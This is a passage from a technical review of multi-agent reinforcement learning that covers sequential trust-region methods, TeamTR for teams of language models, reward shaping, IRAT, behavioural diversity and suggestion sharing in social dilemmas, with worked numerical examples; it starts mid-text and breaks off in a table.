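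These proofs assume exact advantages and a penalty on the largest divergence in any state. The practical version of HATRPO estimates the advantages and caps each agent's average divergence instead. It also reuses the same batch of data for every agent's update. If an earlier agent has become twice as likely to take a recorded action, that action counts double when the next agent learns. For agents updated late in a large team, this weight is a product of many probability ratios, so the estimates can become noisy. HAPPO, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the cap with PPO's clipping.

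Kuba and colleagues first tested the algorithms on three StarCraft maps, with a divergence cap of 0.06. HATRPO, HAPPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate, so the maps were too easy to show which was better. In a second benchmark, each agent controls one part of a simulated robot, such as a single leg. Here the caps for HATRPO were between 0.0001 and 0.001. Both sequential methods, HATRPO and HAPPO, outperformed MAPPO and two other algorithms on every task, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents.

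In further tests, sharing parameters or fixing the order of updates made HATRPO worse, especially with six agents rather than two, though both weakened versions still outperformed MAPPO. HATRPO also outperformed MAPPO when MAPPO's agents had separate parameters, so separate parameters alone don't explain HATRPO's advantage.

### Where the proof needs a team reward

HATRPO's argument works because all the terms in its bound are parts of the same return. When one agent raises its term, it raises the return of every agent on the team.

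With individual rewards, the advantage still splits into parts, but each agent's return has its own sum, and no agent maximises all the parts of any sum. If two players in the public goods game both switch from contributing everything to contributing nothing, each player's payoff rises by 0.25 because of its own switch and falls by 0.75 because of the other's, a total change of −0.5. Both are worse off, although each has increased the only part of its payoff that it controls. Taking turns doesn't help, because keeping the money pays 0.25 more whatever the other player has just done.

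*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the method extends easily to agents with different rewards if it maximises the sum of those rewards. The guarantee then applies to the collective return. However, the sum is a team reward, so it brings back the problems of the previous section, such as the difficulty of telling how much each agent contributed and agents doing worse so that the group can do better. A later section explains a different bound for agents that keep their separate rewards.

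Later work on sequential updates has mostly kept the team reward. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) studies the fully cooperative case. In *Policy Optimization and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Mean-variance Team Stochastic Games*, Hu and Xia (2025) replace the average reward with the average minus a penalty for the reward's variance, which suits problems such as keeping the power flow between local electricity networks and the main grid steady. They prove a similar lower bound for sequential updates, but every agent must still have the same goal.

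### Dividing one divergence budget

HATRPO gives every agent the same cap on policy divergence, even if one has much to learn and another has almost nothing. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026) instead gives the whole team one divergence budget and divides it unequally among the agents. All agents share one reward.

The first method, HATRPO-G, is greedy. For each agent not yet updated, it computes the best update that agent could make with the entire remaining divergence budget. It then divides the agent's expected gain by the divergence the update would use. The algorithm updates the agent with the highest ratio, subtracts that agent's divergence from the budget, and repeats the process with the remaining agents.

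The second method, HATRPO-W, borrows a rule that engineers use to divide power among noisy radio channels. If U is an agent's expected gain, its share of the budget is

max(0, U/λ − 1)

The algorithm adjusts λ until the shares add up to the budget. Agents with little to gain may get nothing.

Shek and colleagues first tested the new methods on two small games, with ten seeds each. In one, the team gets the highest reward only if every agent chooses action 1, but all agents start with a 99% probability of choosing action 0. With four agents, both methods reached 99% of the best reward in fewer steps than HATRPO, and the difference was largest under tight caps. The other game has a low peak in the reward near the starting point and a higher one further away. HATRPO got stuck near the low peak, while the new methods gave one agent a larger allowance and reached the higher one.

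Shek and colleagues used five seeds per task on the simulated robots. Overall, HATRPO-G's final performance was 25.2% better than HATRPO's, and HATRPO-W's was 22.5% better. HATRPO-G's standard deviation was 39% larger, so the small difference between the two is weak evidence about which is better. With 10 to 100 agents, both took about as long to train as HATRPO.

The theory is weaker than these results. For HATRPO-G, Shek and colleagues state that the greedy order achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible expected gain. Their proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that an agent's update adds less once others have updated. The product game above violates this assumption, since agent 2's update is worth 0.25 on its own and 0.75 after agent 1's. The formula for HATRPO-W defines U as the average advantage under the agent's old policy, which is zero by definition, so the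 experiments must have used some other estimate of the gain.

Dividing a budget also requires someone to compare the agents and decide which may change most. In a team with one reward, nobody loses by getting a small share, but if the agents belonged to different owners, an owner whose agent got a small share would progress more slowly towards their own goal.

### Teams of language models

Some language-model systems consist of several models that take turns adding messages to a shared text. Developers can train them one at a time, but each update changes the conversations that the other models will take part in. To save money, a developer may collect sample conversations once at the start of a stage and use them to update every model in turn. The last model then learns from conversations that the updated team would no longer produce. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this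 problem and proposes collecting new conversations before each model's update and limiting how far the update can move that model from its previous policy.

Only one model writes at a time, so the team's divergence in any situation is that of the active model. The divergence for a message is the sum of the divergences for its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one by one. Xie and colleagues estimate it from the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model give to the tokens actually written. They strengthen a penalty or stop the update early when the estimate approaches the cap.

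They also prove a lower bound on the team's improvement over a stage in which each of n models updates once. It subtracts a penalty that depends on the data:

- with new conversations before each update, the penalty is proportional to n × √δ
- with the old conversations, it is proportional to n(n + 1)/2 × √δ

For three models, reusing the conversations doubles the penalty. For eight, it makes it 4.5 times as large.

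This bound is less reassuring than the original one for TRPO. Its penalty depends on the square root of the divergence, so as steps get smaller, the penalty shrinks only as fast as the expected gain. For any discount factor above 0.5, the penalty is larger than the greatest gain a step of the permitted size could bring. The bound therefore limits how much the team can lose but can't guarantee that it improves. Xie and colleagues recommend treating the value they compute during training as a diagnostic.

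The experiments are more persuasive. Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with a cap of 0.01 and one reward for the whole team. The table shows accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TeamTR | 88.1% |
| Adaptive divergence penalty without the cap | 84.9% |
| New conversations after every second update | 79.3% |
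| Old conversations throughout the stage | 71.1% |
| No limit on divergence | 68.3% |

Removing the limit on divergence hurt performance slightly more than reusing old conversations did. On a different mathematics benchmark, with eight smaller models, TeamTR reached 87.9%, compared with 58.7% for training on old conversations. The new conversations added only about 11% to the number of tokens and 12% to the time per update.

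In another experiment, Xie and colleagues replaced the smallest model in a trained team with a stronger one. Accuracy on the competition problems immediately dropped by 18%. They largely avoided the drop by first training the new model on 500 sample contexts until its divergence from the old model was within the cap. They used the old model's policy as the reference because the rest of the team had adapted to it.

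The theory covers only models that take turns, not models that write at the same time. It also assumes that all the models share the same objective.

### What a cap does to self-interested agents

In the two-player public goods game, suppose both players start by contributing their whole budget with probability 0.9. Each learns from its own payoff, and each update may diverge from the previous policy by at most 0.02. A player's payoff rises steadily as it contributes less often, so the best policy within the cap is always at its edge. The size of the advantage from keeping the money, only 0.25 here, doesn't change this.

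| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of contributing** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| **Each player's expected payoff** | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

In the first update, the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.83. Each player gains 0.018 from its own change and loses 0.053 from the other's. The probability falls below 0.1 at the tenth update. Every update is an improvement under the single-agent bound, which takes the other player's policy as fixed, but each one lowers both players' payoffs.

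A tighter cap delays the fall surprisingly little, because the number of updates it takes grows only with the square root of the factor by which the cap shrinks. At a cap of 0.001 the same fall takes about 40 updates, and at 0.0001, a typical value in the robot experiments, it takes about 130. Shek and colleagues ran their small games for 1,000 and 4,000 updates.

The cap limits only how fast the players learn, and the reward determines whether they move toward cooperation. If both players learned from the summed payoff instead, their probability of cooperating would rise from 0.1 to more than 0.9 in ten updates under the same cap of 0.02.

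Results from larger games are consistent with this. In Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, self-interested agents trained with PPO earned no reward, even though PPO's clipping also restrained their updates.

In games with several stable outcomes, a cap can affect which one learning reaches. In Shek and colleagues' game with two peaks, the equal caps led to the worse outcome. In Harvest, however, where restraint could sustain itself, small steps might prevent a single bad update from ending it. This would only help a group that already cooperates, and it would not help in the public goods game or Cleanup, where cooperation does not sustain itself.

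As with the penalty in the first section, the cap fails to stop the slide because the reference policy moves with the player. Ten updates with a divergence of 0.02 each add up to 0.2, but the final policy has a divergence of about 2.2 from the original. If the players had measured the same cap from their original policies, they would have stopped at a probability of 0.83, with an expected payoff of 1.41 each. However, while an owner has a selfish reason to accept a cap that moves with the agent, they have none to accept one that stays fixed at a cooperative policy.

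## Training a selfish policy and a team policy side by side

When one developer owns all the agents, the developer can train a cooperative reference policy along with them and doesn't have to persuade other owners to accept it. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called IRAT. Each agent learns an individual policy from its own reward and a team policy from the team reward, and penalties keep the two policies close. The developer writes the individual rewards as hints, because the team reward comes too rarely for agents to learn much from it. These rewards don't represent the interests of separate owners.

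### Why adding the rewards together fails

In football, the natural team reward is 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. A team that plays at random almost never scores, so its players learn almost nothing about which actions help. A developer can add more frequent individual rewards, such as a bonus for a successful pass and a penalty for running off the pitch.

The simplest way to use such hints is to add them to the team reward, but this changes what the agents are learning to do. In Wang and colleagues' football task, a successful pass earns 0.4 and a goal earns 1, so three passes are worth more than a goal. A goal also ends the training episode, so the agents can't earn any more from passing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case where a robot's total reward for touching the ball outweighs its reward for scoring.

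A smaller pass bonus would reduce the distortion but weaken the hint, so the developer has to find a good weight by trial and error. Some developers also pool all the rewards and divide them equally. Wang and colleagues note that this makes credit assignment harder, because every player is then penalised when one runs off the pitch.

### When an added reward is safe

There is a way to add hints without changing which policies are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. On moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

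F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in learning. Suppose the potential is 0.4 when a player has the ball and 0 when it doesn't, with γ = 0.99. Winning the ball earns 0.396. Losing it on the next step costs 0.4, which discounting reduces to 0.396, so the two cancel exactly. They also cancel if the player keeps the ball for longer, because each step of possession costs 0.004. Winning and losing the ball repeatedly therefore earns nothing.

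The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only those two remain. If the final state has a potential of 0, or the episode never ends, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(first state). No action can change that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011, proving that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves this for agents with different rewards and separate potentials. It also proves that any extra reward without this form changes the equilibria in some games.

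Because potential-based shaping preserves the equilibria, it can't resolve a social dilemma, where a reward has to change the equilibria to make cooperation worthwhile. In the public goods game, each player makes one choice and the game ends, so the extra reward is −Φ(first state) whether the player contributes or not, and keeping the money still pays 0.25 more.

The guarantee is more useful in a cooperative task, but it covers only the best policies and the equilibria, not how quickly agents find them. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its initial estimates of future reward. Shaping therefore works like a first guess, and a bad guess can slow learning. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can improve or worsen performance,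 depending on the task and the potential.

The conditions, which allow the potential to depend on the state and the time, are also easy to break. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward into a potential that also depends on the action, and reports that later researchers showed this method can change the best policy. Those researchers proposed gradually reducing the extra reward to zero instead. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses this approach, reducing the weight on its extra rewards from 1 to 0 over the first 15 million steps. The agents then finish training on the true reward, but if that reward is still rare, they may forget what they learned from the extra rewards.

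Researchers have also tried learning the extra reward. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) train a substitute reward to rank recorded episodes in the same order as the original. They prove that in an environment without randomness, if the two rankings match completely, the substitute preserves each agent's best responses to the others and the equilibria. In path-finding tests, the method helped more as the number of agents grew and rewards became rarer, but with too little exploration the agents got stuck moving back and forth.

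### How IRAT uses two policies

IRAT keeps the rewards separate and connects the policies instead. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Each agent acts with its individual policy, and the algorithm records both its individual reward and the team reward.
2. Two critics per agent estimate how good each action was, one for each reward.
3. The individual policy learns from the individual reward, with limits that depend on how far it is from the team policy.
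4. The team policy learns from the team reward, using the same data.

Once training is over, the agents act with their team policies. The individual policies serve only to explore and collect data.

For each recorded action a, the algorithm compares the agent's two policies with the similarity ratio

σ = π(a | h) / π̂(a | h)

where π is the individual policy, π̂ is the team policy and h is the agent's history of observations and actions. A ratio of 1 means that both policies give the action the same probability. The algorithm then computes a clipped objective,

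clip(σ, 1 − ξ, 1 + ξ) × A

where A is the action's advantage under the individual reward and ξ sets the width of the permitted range. This resembles PPO's objective but measures change from the team policy instead of the agent's own previous policy.

For each action, the algorithm computes both this objective and the ordinary PPO objective. The individual policy uses the larger of the two if σ is at most 1 and the smaller if σ is above 1. This is meant to make the individual policy move quickly when its own reward pushes it towards the team policy, and carefully when that reward pushes it away. The table shows what the formulas imply at the start of an update.

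| | Individual reward favours the action | Individual reward disfavours the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Team policy gives it more probability (σ < 1)** | Moves towards the team policy with an ordinary PPO step | Moves away with a smaller step, or none if σ is below 1 − ξ |
| **Team policy gives it less probability (σ > 1)** | Moves away with an ordinary PPO step | Moves towards the team policy with a larger step, or none if σ is above 1 + ξ |

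The rule only partly does what Wang and colleagues intend. If the individual reward favours an action that the team policy avoids, the individual policy takes a full PPO step away from the team policy, however far apart the two already are. If the individual policy chooses an action much more often than the team policy does, and the individual reward also disfavours that action, the clip removes the update that would move the individual policy back towards the team policy.

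Two KL penalties address these gaps. The individual policy's objective includes the penalty α × KL(π̂, π), where α grows during training, usually from 0 to 1. The penalty draws the individual policy towards the team policy, so the agent collects data in situations that matter to the team.

The team policy π̂ maximises a PPO objective based on the team reward, with the ratio π̂ / π_old, where π_old is the individual policy that collected the data. Its penalty is β × KL(π, π̂), and β shrinks during training, usually from 1 to 0. The team policy therefore imitates skills learned from the individual reward early on, and later optimises only the team reward.

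### One update in numbers

In Wang and colleagues' Attack task, three agents have to reach a small landmark at the same time, but their individual rewards penalise collisions. Suppose an agent near the landmark can move in or stay back. It moves in with probability 0.5 under its individual policy and 0.8 under its team policy. Under the individual reward, moving in has an advantage of −0.4 because a collision is likely, and staying back has an advantage of +0.4.

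For moving in, σ is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so the algorithm uses the larger of PPO's objective and the clipped objective. PPO's is −0.4 and the clipped one is 0.63 × −0.4 = −0.25, so the algorithm uses the clipped one. Its rate of change with respect to the probability of moving in is −0.4/0.8 = −0.5, compared with −0.4/0.5 = −0.8 under PPO.

For staying back, σ is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the algorithm uses PPO's objective, which is smaller at 0.4. This gives the full push of −0.8 against moving in. Each action makes up half the data, so the average push is −0.65. The rule weakens the selfish push by about a fifth but doesn't reverse it.

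The growing penalty can reverse it. The divergence KL(π̂, π) is 0.19 and falls at a rate of 1.2 as the probability of moving in rises, so the penalty adds a push of 1.2α towards moving in. The total push for the same pair of policies therefore changes as α grows during training.

| Stage | α | Push from individual reward | Push from penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
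| Halfway | 0.5 | −0.65 | +0.60 | −0.05 |
| End | 1 | −0.65 | +1.20 | +0.55 |

If α grows steadily, the individual policy starts moving towards the team policy just after the halfway point.

Learning the team policy also depends on the two policies staying close. The team policy moves in 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as often as the individual policy that collected the data, and clipping removes any incentive to go beyond 1.2 times. Even if moving in helped the team in that data, the team policy can't learn to do it more often until the individual policy moves in more often too.

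### Results with helpful, misleading and conflicting hints

Wang and colleagues compared IRAT with six ways of training a single policy. One used only the individual reward, one used only the team reward, and one used their sum. A fourth switched from the individual reward to the team reward partway through training. A fifth used a separate critic for each reward and added the advantages. The sixth was PCGrad, which adjusts conflicting gradients.

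In Predator-Prey, five slow predators chase two faster prey. Each predator gets a penalty for its distance from the nearest prey and a reward of 5 for hitting one, but the team gets a reward of 20 only if at least two predators hit the same prey. Predators can learn to chase from these individual rewards, but not to work together. Agents trained on the team reward alone hardly learned anything, while those trained on the individual reward alone did fairly well. IRAT did best, and all the other methods that combined the two rewards did worse than training on the individual reward alone.

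Negative hints caused part of the trouble by cancelling positive team rewards. The other methods earned more team reward in a version of the task with only positive hints than in the version with both kinds. IRAT did equally well in both versions because it never adds the two rewards together.

The hints are misleading in Spread, where four agents have to find two landmarks and each landmark counts only if at least two agents reach it together. The hint penalizes agents for their distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark, so when they discover the first one, they are suddenly penalized for their distance from the other. Wang and colleagues report that this makes the agents stay where they are and miss the reward for the second landmark. Agents trained with the other methods found at most one landmark per episode. Those trained with IRAT found more, but earned a lower individual reward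 in the later stages of training.

In Attack, the conflict is unavoidable because the agents are much larger than the landmark and can't all reach it without colliding. Each collision carries a penalty of 1 and a successful attack gives the team a reward of 20, so attacking still increases the summed reward unless collisions are very frequent. This is hard to learn because agents often incur the collision penalty but rarely receive the attack reward. Success rates fell during training for agents trained on the individual reward alone and for those trained with two critics or PCGrad. IRAT achieved far more team reward than any other method.

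In Multiwalker, two simulated two-legged robots carry a package together. The team reward is frequent, but the robots are hard to control. IRAT again earned the most reward, which suggests that hints can help even when the team reward isn't rare.

The largest test was five-a-side football on half a pitch, with four seeds per method. IRAT reached an average of 6 goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents trained on the team reward alone had caught up with IRAT by the end of training, at 50 million steps. Adding the rewards together gave a fast start but a lower final score. Agents trained on the individual reward alone got worse after about 15 million steps, as they learned to earn it in ways that didn't lead to goals.

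In football, IRAT therefore learned faster but did not reach a better final policy. In Spread and Attack, agents trained on the team reward alone learned nothing useful, but they trained for only 2 million steps, so longer training might have helped there too. The football opponents were also weak, with difficulty set to 0.05 out of a maximum of 1. None of the methods learned to pass much, despite the bonus for passing, because dribbling into the box and shooting was enough to win.

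### Which parts matter

Wang and colleagues removed parts of IRAT one at a time in Predator-Prey. Without the growing penalty, the individual policy drifted back towards its own reward and the team policy learned less from the data. This fits the worked example, in which the clipping rule weakened the selfish push but only the penalty could reverse it. The clipping rule helped by leading agents to discover the team reward sooner.

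Removing the fading penalty on the team policy made little difference. Wang and colleagues explain that the two policies were already similar in this task because the hints were helpful. They didn't run these tests in Spread or Attack, so it isn't clear which parts matter most when the hints are misleading or conflict with the team's goal.

Choosing IRAT's penalties also takes some work, even though one argument for the method is that developers no longer have to tune the weights in a sum of rewards. The growing penalty reached a weight of 1 or 2 in the small tasks but only 0.005 in football, and the permitted range ξ shrank in most tasks but widened in Multiwalker. Wang and colleagues also don't prove that the team policy improves, unlike the work on updating agents in turn.

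An independent test supports the main result. *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025) compared training methods in a StarCraft battle between small groups of marines. The team reward was 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, and a second reward, the hint, was given for damaging the enemy but not for staying alive. Agents trained on the hint alone or on a sum of the two rewards won about half their battles. Only IRAT and the paper's own method, MATE, consistently won nearly all of them.

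MATE also trains separate policies for the separate rewards, but it doesn't penalize distance between the policies. A controller trained on the true reward chooses which policy acts at each step. Since MATE did as well as IRAT, keeping the rewards separate may matter more than keeping the policies close, at least in this one small battle.

Yang and colleagues also argue that methods like IRAT still change the original objective. This is true while the penalty on the team policy is active, but in most of Wang and colleagues' tasks that penalty fades to zero, and the team policy then learns from the team reward alone. In Multiwalker, however, the penalty weight stopped falling at 0.5.

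Since then, researchers have started using language models to write the hints. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model to rank situations in a rescue task and turns the rankings into potential-based individual rewards. These rewards penalised an agent for standing idle while its teammate made progress, which discourages the laziness that a shared reward can produce.

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) lets language models revise the hints during training, but tests each proposal first. Several copies of the agents train briefly with different proposed hints, while another continues with the old ones. A fixed rule accepts a proposal only if it gives a stable improvement in the true reward. In a food-gathering game, this worked better than keeping one set of hints throughout. The potentials can depend on a record of past events as well as the current state, so Wu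 and colleagues don't assume that the usual guarantee holds and rely on the test against the true reward instead.

### Do closeness penalties make agents too similar?

Team members often need to do different things, and a penalty that pulls policies together might prevent this. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) provide evidence that such differences are valuable in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They built each agent's policy from a part that all agents share and a part of its own. They could set the average distance between the agents' policies to a chosen value by scaling the agents' own parts.

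The football teams trained with a shared reward, using three seeds per setting. In a five-a-side version without kicking, teams of identical agents reached an average score of 0.75, where 1 means scoring in every match. Teams whose agents differed by a controlled amount reached about 1, and one player became a goalkeeper. Identical agents can't divide up roles this way because they all act alike in the same situation, and they often ended up chasing the ball together.

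Making agents more different didn't always help. With two players a side, a moderate distance of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. In the five-a-side version with kicking, agents with no limit on their differences failed to learn the task, apparently because they couldn't share basic skills. Bettini and colleagues played their best diverse team against their best team of identical agents 10,000 times, and the diverse team won 50.6% of the matches. Both teams scored almost every time against the scripted opponent used in training, so identical agents can sometimes learn to play well, but less reliably.

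Whether differences between agents help depends on the task. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, consider agents that divide their effort between several tasks. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. A task's score is the largest effort either agent puts into it, and the team earns the lower of the two scores. Identical agents earn at most 0.5, by splitting their effort equally. If each agent takes a different task, the team earns 1. But if a task's score is the smallest effort either agent puts into it, so that both have to take part, identical agents do just as well as different ones.

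Amir and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Differences between agents help when concentrated effort raises a task's score and even scores across tasks raise the team reward. In their experiments, these differences improved learned policies in the cases the theory predicted. Cleanup is similar because it needs some agents to clean while others pick apples, but Attack is not, because all three agents have to reach the same landmark.

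IRAT's penalties compare the two policies of a single agent, so they don't make different agents alike. One agent's team policy can learn to defend the goal while another's learns to attack, and no penalty compares those two policies. The objection that agents become alike applies to methods that give all agents one policy or pull them all towards the same reference. But even agents that share one network can behave differently if they observe enough. Amir and colleagues found that the advantage of separate networks disappeared once agents could sense one another.

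Individual rewards may even help agents to specialise. Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, argue that a single team reward tends to make agents behave alike. They train a module that gives agents unequal extra rewards at each step to make them compete, and adjust the module to raise the team reward. Their method outperformed several existing ones in StarCraft and football. As in IRAT, the extra rewards serve only to improve the team policy.

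### Whose goals are in conflict

In Attack, IRAT's agents collided more often than agents trained on the individual reward alone, so they earned less individual reward. The lower reward harmed no one, because the developer had invented the collision penalty to help the agents learn. The conflict was between the goal and an imperfect guide to reaching it, which the developer could ignore once it stopped being useful.

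If the robots belonged to three companies and each collision caused real damage, each robot's individual reward would measure its owner's losses, and IRAT would train the robot to accept those losses for the team's benefit. The companies would also have to agree on a team reward and use their own robots to collect data for it.

If the robots had separate owners, an owner could gain by dropping the penalty and letting its robot's individual policy follow that robot's own reward, as in the public goods game. IRAT lets a single developer use individual rewards without being misled by them, but it gives separate owners no reason to use the team policy.

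## Keeping each agent close to what the others suggest

IRAT needs a team reward, but separate owners may not want to agree on one or disclose the individual rewards behind it. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a team reward. Each agent learns from its own reward and suggests actions to the others. It is also penalized for departing from the others' suggestions, which serve as its reference policy.

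Jin and colleagues give the example of an electricity grid where the price rises with total demand. Every household would like the others to use less power at peak times, whether or not it cuts its own use. A household may not want to reveal its finances or daily routine, but it can still ask its neighbours to use less. Jin and colleagues assume that other dilemmas work the same way. If an agent gains from the others' cooperation whatever it does itself, even its selfish suggestions will be requests to cooperate.

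### Why selfish suggestions can help

Jin and colleagues designed a game, cooperative predation, in which each predator moves towards a prey or away from it. With N predators, each gets −1 if all of them approach and −2N + 1 if none do. If only some approach, those who do get −2N and the others get 0. For two predators, one predator's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other approaches | Other stays away |
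|---|---|---|
| **Predator approaches** | −1 | −4 |
| **Predator stays away** | 0 | −3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the public goods game from the first section with every payoff multiplied by 4 and then reduced by 7. Approaching lowers a predator's own payoff by 1 and raises the other predator's by 3, whatever the other does. The selfish gradient is therefore −1 and the collective gradient is +2.

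The missing 3 is part of the other predator's reward. That predator gains 3 when its partner approaches, and it uses this value to compute which action to suggest. The suggestion therefore gives the partner some information about the reward without including the reward itself.

### The bound on the collective return

Each agent learns a policy for itself and a suggested policy for each of the other agents. Jin and colleagues call this set of policies a suggesting joint policy. Only the agent's own policy directly controls actions.

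The derivation starts from the bound for TRPO, applied to the summed return as if one learner controlled everybody. That bound contains the summed advantage of the new joint policy, which no agent can compute without knowing the others' rewards and policies. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem in three steps:

1. As in HATRPO, they replace the divergence of the joint policy with the sum of the agents' individual divergences.
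2. They calculate each agent's expected advantage as if everyone followed that agent's plan, so an agent can estimate its own term from its own reward.
3. They subtract an upper limit on the error that this replacement causes.

For agent i, the error is at most

max|Aᵢ| × sum of [ d(s) × |planᵢ − actual| ]

The sum covers all states and joint actions. The discounted number of visits to state s under the old policies is d(s). The last factor is the difference between the probabilities that the agent's plan and the agents' actual policies give to the joint action. Since xy is never more than (x² + y²)/2, Jin and colleagues replace each product with half the sum of the two squares. (One line of their proof takes the absolute value of the whole sum instead of each difference, which would always make it zero. Correcting this leaves the final result unchanged.)

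The complete bound is

new collective return ≥ old collective return + G − C × D − M − F

- G is the sum of the agents' expected advantages, each calculated under that agent's own plan.
- D adds up how far each agent's policy has moved, measured by the divergence in the state where it moved most. C is the same constant as in TRPO, but with the summed advantage in place of a single agent's.
- M is the cost of inaccurate suggestions. For each agent, it is ½ max|Aᵢ| times the sum of the squared differences between the agent's plan and the actual policies.
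- F is the other half of the split. For each agent, it is ½ max|Aᵢ| times the number of joint actions times the sum of d(s)² over all states.

### Why the bound does not guarantee improvement

Suppose no agent changes its policy and every suggestion exactly matches what the other agents do. Then G, D and M are zero and the collective return stays the same, but the bound is lower than that return by F.

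TRPO's guarantee depends on its bound equalling the current return when the policy doesn't change. F prevents this equality, so the agents can find the policies and suggestions that maximise the bound and still end up with a lower collective return.

The gap is large even in the predation game. If two predators make a single decision and each approaches with probability 0.5, each has an expected return of −2, so the expected collective return is −4. The largest advantage is 2. With four joint actions, F is 2 × ½ × 2 × 4 = 8. The bound therefore guarantees only that the collective return won't fall below −12, although the worst possible outcome is −6.

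Jin and colleagues leave F out of the optimisation, which doesn't affect which policies maximise the bound because F depends only on the old ones. They also argue that F stays moderate because each agent typically has only 2 to 10 actions. But F grows with the number of joint actions, which multiplies with every added agent. Eight predators with two actions each have 256 joint actions. If they all approach with probability 0.5, F is 8,192, while the best and worst possible collective returns differ by only 112. Eight agents with ten actions each would have 100 million joint actions.

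In a game with a single decision, F is always at least twice the largest possible G, so the bound can never show that an update is an improvement. In longer games it can in principle, but only if the agents' visits are spread thinly over many states. With 256 joint actions, d(s) must be below 1/128 for a typical visited state.

This weakness comes from splitting the product into two squares. If Jin and colleagues had kept the product, the error would be zero whenever the suggestions were exact, and the bound would equal the current return when nothing changed. Their theorem gives agents a reason to limit the distance between suggestions and policies, but evidence that the method raises the collective return has to come from experiments.

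### One problem for each agent

Once the old return and F are gone, each agent can work on its own part of the bound. It chooses its policy and its suggestions to maximise its own expected advantage under its plan, subject to three constraints:

- (a) Its policy may not diverge too far from its own previous policy.
- (b) Its suggestion to each other agent must stay close to that agent's actual policy.
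- (c) Its policy must stay close to what each other agent suggests to it.

The first constraint is the familiar trust region. The second keeps the agent from planning as if its partners will do whatever suits it. Only the third makes the agent take the others' interests into account.

For (b) and (c), the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Jin and colleagues multiply it by κᵢ, the size of agent i's largest advantage, which makes the constraint stricter when the agent's choice of action has a larger effect on its expected return.

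In the practical algorithm, clipping takes the place of (a) and penalties take the place of (b) and (c). After each episode, the agents send their neighbours two sets of probabilities for every state they visited: those of their own policies and those they suggest. Each agent then maximises the average of

min( r × q × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × q × A ) − κρ × (distance in b + distance in c)

As in PPO, r is the ratio of the new to the old probability of the agent's own action. The factor q is the ratio of the probability the agent suggests for its neighbours' actions to the probability those actions actually had. If a partner approaches half the time and the agent suggests a probability of 0.8, a recorded approach is weighted by 1.6 and a recorded retreat by 0.4. The agent therefore learns as if its partner had followed the suggestion. It also learns what to suggest, because raising the suggested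 probability of actions with a positive advantage increases the objective.

The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalties. Each penalty applies only at steps where the advantage would push the two policies further apart. Jin and colleagues replace the largest advantage in κ with the average size of the estimated advantages, because a single overestimate could distort the maximum.

### A toy calculation

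To see how the penalty changes behaviour, reduce the predation game to a single decision and give the squared distance a fixed weight w. Suppose that a predator's partner suggests that it always approach. If the predator approaches with probability p, approaching costs it p on average. The distance is 2(1 − p)², because both action probabilities differ from the suggestion by 1 − p. The predator therefore maximises

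−p − 2w(1 − p)²

The best choice is p = 1 − 1/(4w) if w is above 0.25, and p = 0 otherwise.

| Penalty weight w | 0.25 or less | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of approaching** | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

When the penalty's weight is below the threshold, the suggestion has no effect. Above the threshold, the predator becomes more likely to cooperate as the weight rises, but never certain to, because the push from the penalty falls to zero as the policy reaches the suggestion, while the gain from defecting stays at 1.

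In practice, constraint (b) keeps the suggestion near the partner's current behaviour, so it would not start at 1. With the same weight w, the best suggestion is the partner's current probability of approaching plus 3/(4w), capped at 1. The partner's best response is the suggestion minus 1/(4w). With w = 2.5 and both predators starting at 0.1, their probabilities of approaching change as follows, ignoring the limit on the size of each update.

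| Round | Suggested probability | Actual probability | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.1 | −2.8 |
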